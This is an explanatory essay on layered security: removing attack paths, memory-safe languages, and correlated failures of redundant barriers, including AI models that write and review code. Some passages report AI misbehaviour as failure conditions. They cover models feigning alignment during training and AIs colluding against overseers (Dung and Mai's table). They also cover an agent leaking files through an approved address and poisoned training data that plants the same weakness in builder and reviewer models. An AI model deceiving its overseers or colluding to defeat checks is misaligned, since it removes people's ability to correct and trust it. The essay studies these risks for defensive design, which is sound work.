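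Some of what developers call layers adds no depth. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares a language model to a donut, a single slice with a hole in it. Better instructions or more robust training may shrink the hole, but the model is still one slice, and depth requires separate components elsewhere in the application. By that standard, OpenAI's several forms of training count as one layer. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, recommend input filters as an agent's first protection and output filters as its last, with privilege separation built into the design.

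Published defenses also cover threats unevenly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts them into 28 categories by the part of the agent system they protect and the time scale of the attack. It found no defenses in seven categories, and most of the defenses were in areas where researchers had already studied attacks well.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." Developers can calculate that value only if they measure how often each safeguard fails and how often several fail together. They also have to use the safeguards. In October 2026, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that AI companies had often not deployed safeguards on models they ran internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

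## The case for removing options instead of adding barriers

Some engineers would rather remove a path than guard it, because defenders seldom know how often a barrier fails. Even the most skilled attackers can't use a connection that doesn't exist or steal a password that nobody stored. On this view, the owners of a growing system should ask whether they need each new option before deciding how to protect it.

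### Small mechanisms and few powers

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out two principles behind this position. Economy of mechanism means keeping a design as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use rarely reveals a flaw that lets intruders in, because ordinary users don't try to break in. Finding such flaws requires close inspection of the design, which is possible only if the design is small. Least privilege means giving each user and program only the powers needed for the job. This limits the damage from an error or attack and leaves fewer powerful programs that can affect one another.

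Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended fail-safe defaults, which Wagner's slides, *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, summarize as basing access on permission rather than exclusion. When the set of options is open-ended, nobody can list every dangerous action to forbid. A list of permitted actions blocks even the dangerous ones that nobody thought of.

For the Columbia University computer scientist Bellovin, in *Complexity and Security*, the real issue is interaction. A secure program must interact with the outside as little as possible and control every interaction. Complexity inside the program matters too, because any line of code may affect any other. In theory, the difficulty of understanding a program of n lines therefore grows with n². If programmers divide it into m modules that affect one another only through narrow interfaces, the difficulty falls to roughly

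m × (n ÷ m)² + (m × ε)²

where ε is the size of each module's interface. For a program of 10,000 lines, n² is 100 million. With 100 modules and interfaces of five lines each, the result is 1.25 million, or one eightieth as much.

Bellovin's example is a file-transfer program from 1986 that handled login commands with the same code as all its other commands. A command that should have had no effect before login could change information that the login check relied on, so the check failed. Bellovin considers it safer to put the login code in a separate program that can only log people in than to block that particular command. During login the rest of the code "simply doesn't exist", so none of its commands can interfere, including those that nobody has tested.

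Bellovin thinks some programs, such as web browsers, are unavoidably complex, and he recommends running their risky parts in separate sandboxes. Separation also has drawbacks, since moving a password database to its own machine adds an interface, more code and a new way for logins to fail. He concludes that whether the move is worthwhile depends on the threat and the interface. An interface that reports only whether a login is valid gives an intruder much less access than one that accepts any query.

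### Removing a whole class of flaws

Developers who fix flaws one at a time do nothing to stop new ones from arriving. The number of unfixed flaws then levels off at

new flaws per month × average months until a fix

The Cloud Security Alliance uses an equivalent formula, the rate at which flaws arrive divided by the rate at which defenders fix them. Suppose 100 flaws arrive each month and last two months on average, so 200 are open at any time. If 70% of them belong to one class and developers make that class impossible, the number falls to 60. To get the same result by fixing flaws faster, defenders would have to cut the average fix time from two months to about 18 days and keep up that pace indefinitely.

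Removing a class also removes any bugs in it that only the attacker has found, as Anderson's compiler would do for stack overflows.

Memory-safety flaws are the main example. In C and C++, a mistake can make a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers can often exploit this. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most such mistakes, either by rejecting the faulty program when it is compiled or by stopping it before it does damage.

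Google concentrated on writing new Android code in safer languages instead of rewriting all the old code. *Rust in Android*, by Google's Vander Stoep (2025), reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's total for the first time in 2025. The share was above 70% in 2019. If the number of other flaws had stayed the same, memory-safety flaws would have fallen by nearly 90% and total flaws by more than 60%. But the share would also fall if other flaws became more common, so the share alone can't establish the size of the improvement.

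Vander Stoep also compared the languages' flaw rates. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Google had found one in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. The Rust estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single flaw and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even five flaws would put the Rust rate at only a thousandth of the C and C++ rate.

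The switch to Rust did not slow developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

Google still needs barriers, as its one Rust flaw showed. An operating system has to communicate with hardware and older code, so it needs some code that Rust can't fully check. Programmers mark this code "unsafe", and it makes up about 4% of Android's Rust. Google found the flaw before public release, and Android's usual memory manager would have made it unexploitable anyway. The manager surrounds certain blocks of memory with forbidden areas and crashes the program if it strays into one. Vander Stoep argues that removing flaws also strengthens the remaining barriers, since attackers combine memory-safety flaws to get past them.

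Many other openings remain. Google fixed 216 Android flaws in November 2026, 23 of them critical (The Hacker News, *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE*, 2026). The following month it fixed 85 more, including two that could let an attacker run code on a device without any user action (The Hacker News, *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE*, 2026).

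Formal verification can rule out more kinds of flaw, usually in small components. Engineers specify what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program does it for every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Long programs are much harder to verify than short ones, so the method depends on economy of mechanism. Anderson similarly suggests making the critical part of a system small enough that engineers can find all its bugs. The Alliance expects verified components and memory-safe languages to reduce the number of new flaws, but to do little for old software, such as a factory controller that nobody can update without breaking other programs.

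A proof also can't correct a bad specification. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes a filter that let an AI agent send data only to approved addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own service, which the product needed to work. Files went out through that address to an outsider's account. The filter had checked the destination as intended, so a proof that it followed its list would have been correct but would not have prevented the leak. Anthropic now treats approving an address as giving permission to use every function available there.

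### Deleting paths

The Alliance draws a similar distinction for whole networks. An inline boundary, such as a firewall or a password check, makes a path harder to use. A detective boundary, such as a decoy, raises an alarm. A path-deletion boundary removes the path, for instance by preventing office computers from connecting to the customer database at all.

In the earlier example of 1,000 paths with three barriers each, deleting 900 paths lowers the chance of a breach from 63% to about 9.5%. Adding a fourth barrier to every path has the same effect, but only if it fails independently of the other three. A deleted path stays closed even if other barriers fail. But defenders must delete the right paths. The Alliance argues that cutting 10% of a system can matter more than cutting 50% if the smaller cut removes the routes to the most important machines.

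Dividing a network into zones can remove many paths at once. Splitting a thousand fully connected machines into 20 isolated zones of 50 cuts the number of connected pairs from 499,500 to 24,500. Allowing one controlled connection between each pair of zones adds 190, which brings the total to about 5% of the original. Zero Trust, an approach that blocks every connection unless someone has explicitly allowed it, applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to networks.

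However, deleted paths can come back. Blocking a network connection may leave a login permission or access token that leads to the same data. Staff also make exceptions and forget them. The Alliance writes, "The diagram says deleted; the runtime says still reachable." It therefore recommends continually testing that closed paths are still closed.

Retiring a whole system is the most thorough deletion, and the Alliance considers it the most underused option. Most organizations add systems faster than they retire them, and often nobody has the authority to turn an old one off. In Mogull's experience as a consultant, mature organizations that work hard at removing systems, isolating them and moving them to outside providers still keep 40–50% of their original attack surface. If the deleted paths are typical of the rest, halving the total number of paths helps only as much as adding one barrier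 that fails half the time.

### The charge against stacking

Some critics go further and argue that extra barriers can make a system less secure. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials sent more guards to nuclear facilities. The political scientist Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire through three mechanisms:

- Common-mode error, also called common-cause failure, means that one fault defeats every component. Each new guard could be an insider who helps the attackers past the others.
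- Social shirking means that people take less care when they expect others to do the job.
- Overcompensation means that people who feel safer take more risks, for instance by operating more dangerous facilities.

Sagan illustrated common-mode error with aircraft engines. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.1% chance of catching fire and destroying the plane. With one engine, the chance of losing the plane is about 1.1%. A second engine cuts it to about 0.21%, because the plane can fly on either. A third raises it to about 0.30%, because the added risk of fire is greater than the reduction in the risk of losing all power.

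The designer Norman (2004) added a fourth mechanism in *With safety and security, more can be less*. Dedicated workers defeat security measures that get in the way of their work, for instance by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket.

How much shirking matters depends on how quickly each guard's effort declines as guards are added. Sagan assumed that one guard would be 75% effective and that each additional guard would take 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead assumed that each additional guard would reduce everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

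| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the proportional version more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and evidently don't expect a force to become useless once it reaches six guards. He also pointed out that a larger force can require two people for critical tasks, and that one traitor among 20 guards does less harm than one among five. But no public data showed how strong any of these effects were. He proposed measuring them in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already conduct.

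Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation. Only common-mode error reduced security by itself. As managers hired more guards than they could supervise, infiltrators got in, security fell, and the managers responded by hiring even more. Shirking made this worse, but on its own it didn't cause added guards to reduce security. The shirking result depends on his assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, so enough new guards can always make up for shirking. He recommended expanding supervision along with the guard force.

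Sagan's argument therefore shows that layers can backfire, not that they usually do. Shirking can still affect software systems because people operate them. Anthropic once relied on users to approve an AI agent's riskier actions, and they approved about 93% of requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention as requests became more frequent. It then added a sandbox that allowed changes to files in the working folder and blocked network access by default, which reduced approval requests by 84%.

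A barrier can also give attackers a way in. A VPN gateway, which lets staff connect to a company network from elsewhere, has to accept connections from the internet and pass them inside, so a flaw in it may let an attacker past the outer defenses. Bellovin writes that bugs are just as likely in security software as in ordinary applications, and cites a serious flaw in a server for checking YubiKeys, small devices used to log in. In 1994, he and Bill Cheswick recommended firewalls because most computers ran too many large programs to be safe. He notes that firewalls were small and simple then but no longer are.

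Anthropic had a similar experience with the software that contains its agents. The widely used isolation tools held, but the traffic filter it built itself failed. Human guards can also steal what they are hired to protect. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. That figure leaves out the thefts that guards prevented, so it doesn't show that the facilities would have been safer without them.

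Whether a flawed barrier is worth adding depends on how likely a breach already is. Suppose a security product stops nine attacks in ten on every path but has a 5% chance of letting an attacker in through a flaw of its own. It lowers the chance of a breach from 63% to about 14% in the system with 1,000 paths, but raises it from 1% to about 5% in a safer system.

*Defense in Depth: An Impractical Strategy for a Cyber World* (Small, 2011) rejects layered defense entirely. Small argues that in war, layers slow an enemy down so that the defender can counterattack and destroy it. Companies can't legally counterattack, so attackers keep returning while the layers become expensive and hard to manage. His evidence is a list of well-known companies and agencies that were breached despite layered defenses. The list omits attacks that layers stopped and doesn't compare these organizations with any that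 had fewer layers. It includes the 2011 theft from the security company RSA, which led to the intrusion that Lockheed Martin caught. Small's remedy also includes overlapping products that catch what the others miss, and he concedes that it would increase complexity and cost. He is more persuasive when he argues that defenders should concentrate on stopping data from leaving, since some intruders will always get in.

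### What removal costs

Removing an option also takes it away from the people who use it. Anthropic writes that by May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, and that this access made its developers more productive. The company says that better safeguards and training had made failures less likely, although a failure could do more damage. As agents became able to do the work of a person or a team, not using them also meant giving up more.

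Resisting this pressure requires someone with the authority to refuse. Bellovin describes how Microsoft once ruled that no part of a product could increase its attack-surface score, the measure Howard had devised. Microsoft's security group could block a release.

Anthropic's products show the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Its chat service runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Little can go wrong there, but the agent can do less. Claude Code, its programming agent, works on the user's computer because it would be of limited use without the files there. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could reach only the folders the user had chosen. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's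 main program out of it and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the connections to local tools, partly because some of them needed to reach other programs on the computer.

A strict enough barrier also removes options. Saltzer and Schroeder defined complete isolation as a division into compartments between which no information or control can flow. If login details never enter an agent's sandbox, they can't leak from it through a user's carelessness, the agent's own behavior or an outside attack. But most useful work requires some flow between compartments, and each opening that allows it needs guarding.

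Isolation can also make intruders harder to detect. Anthropic's business customers found that their security software couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. The company lets them retrieve activity logs afterward but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A defender who relies on the intruder's dilemma may therefore lose some chances to notice an attack.

Limiting what a program can do sometimes makes it more useful. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change it, and that an agent in a tight enough sandbox can work without asking for approval at every step.

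## Whether barriers fail independently

The options that a system's owner can't remove still need guarding, usually by more than one barrier. The formula for paths and barriers multiplies the barriers' failure rates, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently, meaning that one barrier's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The best-known test of this kind of assumption comes from research on software reliability, which didn't involve attackers.

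### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions both fail on one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was running two separately written programs in the flap controls of its A310, and Swedish State Railways was using the same idea for signals.

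In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a large experiment testing the assumption. Working from the same specification, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program.

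Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed at once. If the failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with joint failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

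All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed involved programs from both universities, so the students had not copied a local habit. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

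Supporters of N-version programming, led by the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson cited a NASA study of 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own, whose results also rejected independence. They added that the critics' latest experiment had given programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed the algorithms, leaving the versions little room to differ. Knight and Leveson also found that programs could fail together because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code.

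Redundancy still helped a great deal, though much less than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson give an average of about 700 failures per million inputs for a single program and 40 for a majority vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million inputs. The programs were only a few hundred lines long and solved a single problem, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

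### Why separate work goes wrong together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let Θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Θ varies from input to input, and E[Θ], its average, is the failure rate of a typical program. Two programs chosen at random both fail on a given input with probability Θ², so over all inputs they fail together with probability

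E[Θ²] = (E[Θ])² + Var(Θ)

Here (E[Θ])² is the product of the two failure rates, and Var(Θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. Because a variance is never negative, multiplying the rates underestimates how often both barriers fail, unless every input is equally hard, in which case the product is exact.

The same formula applies to barriers of one general kind. Suppose each barrier misses 1% of attacks that are easy to spot and 19% of attacks that are hard to spot, and half of all attacks are of each kind. Each barrier then misses 10% on average, and multiplying the averages for two barriers suggests that both miss 1% of attacks. But they both miss 0.01% of the easy attacks and 3.61% of the hard ones, which averages 1.81%. The extra 0.81 percentage points is the variance in the miss rate between easy and hard attacks. Three barriers all miss 0.34% of attacks,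 more than three times the 0.1% that multiplying the averages gives. This ratio grows with each barrier because the attacks that reach the later barriers are mostly hard ones.

Assuming independence can cause a large error even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee invented an example in which an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs would be more than 100,000 times as reliable as one program if they failed independently, but it was about 100 times as reliable when some inputs were harder than others. They then needed 17 programs instead of five to get the failure rate below one in a billion.

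Adding versions of a program to a majority vote can do harm, because a larger group is more likely to return the wrong answer on an input that most programmers get wrong. But when barriers are placed one behind another, an attack must get past all of them, so an extra barrier can't make a shared blind spot worse. It may still create other dangers, as in Sagan's example of the third aircraft engine.

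### Choosing barriers that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller replied that deliberately different methods may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this result to intrusion detectors. For detectors A and B, the chance that both miss an attack is

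Q_A × Q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B are the chances that A and B miss a particular attack, and Q_A and Q_B are their averages over all attacks. Cov, the covariance, is positive if the two detectors tend to miss the same attacks and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. Unlike a variance, it can be below zero, so two barriers can do better than independence.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack. Detector A misses 1% of the first kind and 19% of the second, and detector B does the reverse. Each misses 10% of attacks on average, but together they miss only 0.19% of either kind. They would together miss 1% if their misses were independent across all attacks, and 1.81% if they had the same weakness.

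So the two best detectors don't always make the best pair. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of easy attacks and 19% of hard ones, while a third misses 12% of both. The third is the worst on average, but pairing it with either of the others lets through 1.2% of attacks, while pairing the other two lets through 1.81%. A defender can discover this only by testing detectors on each type of attack separately. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the few published tests often gave only an overall average.

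Littlewood and Strigini's formula assumes that the detectors fail independently on any given attack. Outside conditions can break that assumption, for instance if heavy network traffic makes both detectors less effective. They suggest treating the same attack under heavy and light traffic as two types of attack.

### What a common cause does

Barriers can also share something that defeats all of them at once, such as an administrator's password. Suppose three barriers each fail 10% of the time, as before, but a tenth of each barrier's failures come from one event that they share. That event happens 1% of the time. When it doesn't happen, each barrier fails about 9.1% of the time, which keeps its overall rate at 10%. The chance that all three fail is then

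0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.1%

instead of 0.1%. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of barriers and to a system with 100 paths.

| Barriers on each path | All fail, if independent | Breach over 100 paths | All fail, with a tenth shared | Breach over 100 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 63% | 1.8% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 66% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |

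With the shared event, the fourth and fifth barriers reduce the risk very little, because adding barriers can't bring the chance that they all fail together below 1%. With three barriers, eliminating the shared event would lower the chance of a breach from 66% to about 7%. The rule of thumb that one more barrier offsets a tenfold increase in paths therefore no longer holds once shared events cause most joint failures.

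If only 1% of each barrier's failures were shared by all three, the chance that all three fail would be about 0.2%, double the figure if they failed independently. Testing each barrier alone would not reveal the difference.

The table assumes a separate shared event for each path. If a single event covered all 100 paths, the chance of a breach with three barriers would be about 8%, slightly lower than with full independence. But every path would be open at once one time in a hundred.

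### Programs written by AI

AI models make it easy to produce many versions of a program, or many reviewers for a single program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They made 69 attempts at the original specification, using various combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

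More than half of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems.

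Voting also helped the agents' programs, reducing the average from 387 failures per million for one program to 131 for a majority of three, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen to about 0.3. Voting cut the agents' failures only to about a third, compared with about a seventeenth for the students', although a few bad programs strongly affect both averages.

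Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites a broader study as evidence that AI models share blind spots. In that study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. Two-thirds of these were edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

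For each pair of solutions to the same problem, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected, as did 72% on edge cases. This comparison treats the tests within each group as equally hard, so some of the excess comes from variation in test difficulty, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, rather than from similarities between the models.

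The researchers then simulated majority votes. A single solution passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote among three solutions and 91% for a vote among five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, the figures were only 27% and 24%. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all.

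The choice of models mattered much more. The least correlated pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible improvement in votes among five. Even so, no pair of models was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which was right 98% of the time. A defender with one very good barrier and several mediocre ones may therefore gain little by giving each an equal vote. In most security systems, though, any one barrier can stop an attack, so the voting results don't show how much an extra barrier would add.

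Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty solutions. In one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used overall totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. Barriers that fail on different attacks may likewise fail for the same reason.

It is unclear whether the problem will shrink as models improve. The stronger models in this study had less in common with the others, apparently because they avoided the simple mistakes that weak models share. But Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues that found that errors became more correlated as models became more capable. The twelve models did not include the largest available, and contest problems have clearer requirements than most real software.

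### AI that checks AI

Ghanem carries the argument over to security work in which one family of models writes the code, reviews it and tests it. If a model tends to write a certain flaw because it considers the code normal, a reviewer with the same training is likely to consider it normal too. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

share of the builder's own flaws that the reviewer misses ÷ share of other flaws that the reviewer misses

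A ratio of 1 means the barriers fail independently. Suppose a model writes a flaw into 10% of its programs, and a reviewer misses 10% of flaws planted by someone else but 30% of those the model wrote. The ratio is 3, and 3% of programs end up with a flaw the reviewer missed, instead of 1%. Ghanem presents the claim that builder, reviewer and tester all fail together as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured all three roles at once. There are also still few direct measurements of how layered checks on AI agents fail together.

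The training methods developers use to make models safe may also overlap. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compared seven alignment techniques, or methods for making AI systems act as people intend. Three train a model on judgments of its answers. The judgments come from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from another AI in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and from a less capable supervisor in weak-to-strong generalization. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and changes it. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for AI helpers, and developers train the next AI on the combined results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't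 pursue goals of its own.

Dung and Mai checked each technique against seven conditions that might make it fail:

- cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance
- capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden leaps
- early deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals
- collusion: AIs that should check one another cooperate against people
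- emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas
- hard-to-judge work: judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- bad generalization: a model behaves well in situations like its training and dangerously elsewhere.

The table gives their verdicts on whether each condition threatens each technique.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard-to-judge work | Bad generalization |
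|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |

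RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are inexpensive and fit the way developers already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. By these verdicts, a developer who adds RLAIF to RLHF gains no protection against the conditions that threaten RLHF. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only threat they clearly share is bad generalization. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them. They also argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can deserve more research than a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others, much as the weakest of three intrusion detectors can improve a pair.

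These verdicts come from reasoning and a reading of the literature, not from experiments, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. The table contains no probabilities, so it can't show how often two techniques would fail together, and techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions. Some verdicts are debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as unaffected by deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write that the helpers may be prone to both. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which developers could add as separate layers. No one yet knows whether debate works in practice or combines well with the other methods.

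### Why an attacker is worse than bad luck

The software experiments used random inputs, but an attacker chooses them, which changes how often the hard cases arrive. Littlewood and Strigini note that some security specialists reject probability because attackers choose their inputs, but still consider it useful themselves, because the defender doesn't know which attack will come next and the attacker doesn't fully know the system.

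The next table again shows two barriers that each miss 10% of attacks on average, but now the attacker knows which kind of attack works best.

| Weaknesses of the two barriers | Random attack gets past both | Chosen attack gets past both |
|---|---|---|
| Each misses 10% of both kinds | 1% | 1% |
| Both miss 1% of one kind and 19% of the other | 1.81% | 3.61% |
| One misses 1% and 19%, the other 19% and 1% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

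Choosing the attack instead of attacking at random doubles the attacker's success rate if the barriers share a weakness, but gains nothing if their weaknesses are opposite. The difference grows with more barriers and more paths. With three barriers that share the weakness on each of 100 paths, the chance of a breach is about 29% for random attacks and 50% for chosen ones, compared with 9.5% if the barriers failed independently.

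An attacker can also turn a rare failure into a certain one. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, the worst trios of agent-written programs failed on only 419 inputs in a million, but someone who found one of those inputs could use it to cause a failure every time. Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until someone fixes it, so the failure rate measured before the discovery is of little use for predicting the rate afterward.

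Some attackers can create the common cause themselves. An attacker who corrupts public data that many developers train on could plant the same weakness in the model that writes the code and the one that reviews it. Ghanem adds that inputs designed to fool one model often fool others with a similar structure, so an attacker can develop them on one model and use them against the others.

Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's 13 root servers, which are at the top of the system that translates web names into addresses, to show that the same set of copies can be strong or weak. A fire at one site doesn't make a fire at another more likely. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of guessing one. But if all the servers run software with the same flaw, breaking into all 13 takes hardly more effort than breaking into one. And if corrupting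 one server is enough to corrupt the whole group, each copy gives the attacker another way in instead of another barrier to get through.

### What real diversity requires

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three degrees of effort to keep barriers from failing together. Separation keeps barriers away from common influences, for instance by giving them different power supplies or development teams. Forced diversity requires the barriers themselves to differ, for instance in their algorithms. Tailored diversity makes each barrier strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Separation alone did not make the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students fail independently. Most of the security proposals that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed stopped at separation or forced diversity, in the hope that different products would have different flaws.

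A defender who knows what kind of attack to expect can tailor the barriers to it. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, describes systems that run several variants of a program on the same input. For certain classes of attack, the designers make the variants differ so that no single input can compromise all of them. This defense doesn't depend on a secret, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing how the system works. The guarantee doesn't extend to other classes of attack.

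AI models from different companies are less independent than they seem. The companies train on much of the same public data and may use the same base models and similar safety training and tests. Ghanem recommends adding checks that work on another principle. For example, a tool that stops a program when it accesses memory outside its bounds doesn't rely on what a language model has learned about safe code. Such tools catch only the flaws they were built to detect, and neither they nor a second model can correct a bad specification.

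Human reviewers also add diversity, but a person who reads an AI's verdict before forming an opinion may adopt its mistakes. Ghanem therefore suggests that reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the AI's, and that they occasionally receive planted errors to keep them alert.

Defenders also have to test barriers together. If each of three barriers fails 10% of the time, testing them one by one gives the same result whether or not they share failures. In 1,000 simulated attacks on all three, about one should get through if the barriers fail independently, and about 11 if a tenth of their failures are shared. That difference is large enough to notice, provided the simulated attacks resemble real ones. Ghanem advises repeating the measurement whenever a developer updates a model, since an update can give two checks a new weakness in common.

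## Whether the openings can be used up

Defenders would depend less on barriers if they could find and fix every flaw that lets attackers in. In 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether flaws in software are sparse or dense. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) explained why the difference matters. Removing one flaw from a program that has six is a real improvement, but removing one from a program that has six thousand makes no detectable difference, so the effort of finding it is wasted.

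Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough for one buyer to corner the world market in them. Schneier called them plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing many of the easy ones would still help a lot. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes both and concludes that modern software in use always has more flaws to find. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are sparse within one product, so enough searching can secure the Chrome browser or OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. But the world has an enormous amount of code, and it changes so fast that new flaws keep appearing.

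### Counting what nobody has found

Geer proposed settling the question with a method that biologists use to count frogs. They catch some frogs, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked frogs in the second batch should be close to the share of the whole pond that they marked, so the estimate for the pond is

first catch × second catch ÷ marked frogs in the second catch

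If 41 frogs are caught and marked, and six of the 62 caught later have marks, the estimate is about 424 frogs, or 377 with a correction for small samples. To apply this to software, two teams search the same program separately and count the flaws both find. If each team finds 50 flaws, an overlap of 25 implies that the program has about 100, while an overlap of one implies about 2,500.

The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are much easier to find than others, both teams will find those, and the estimate will be too low. If the teams use different techniques, their findings will overlap less, and the estimate will be too high.

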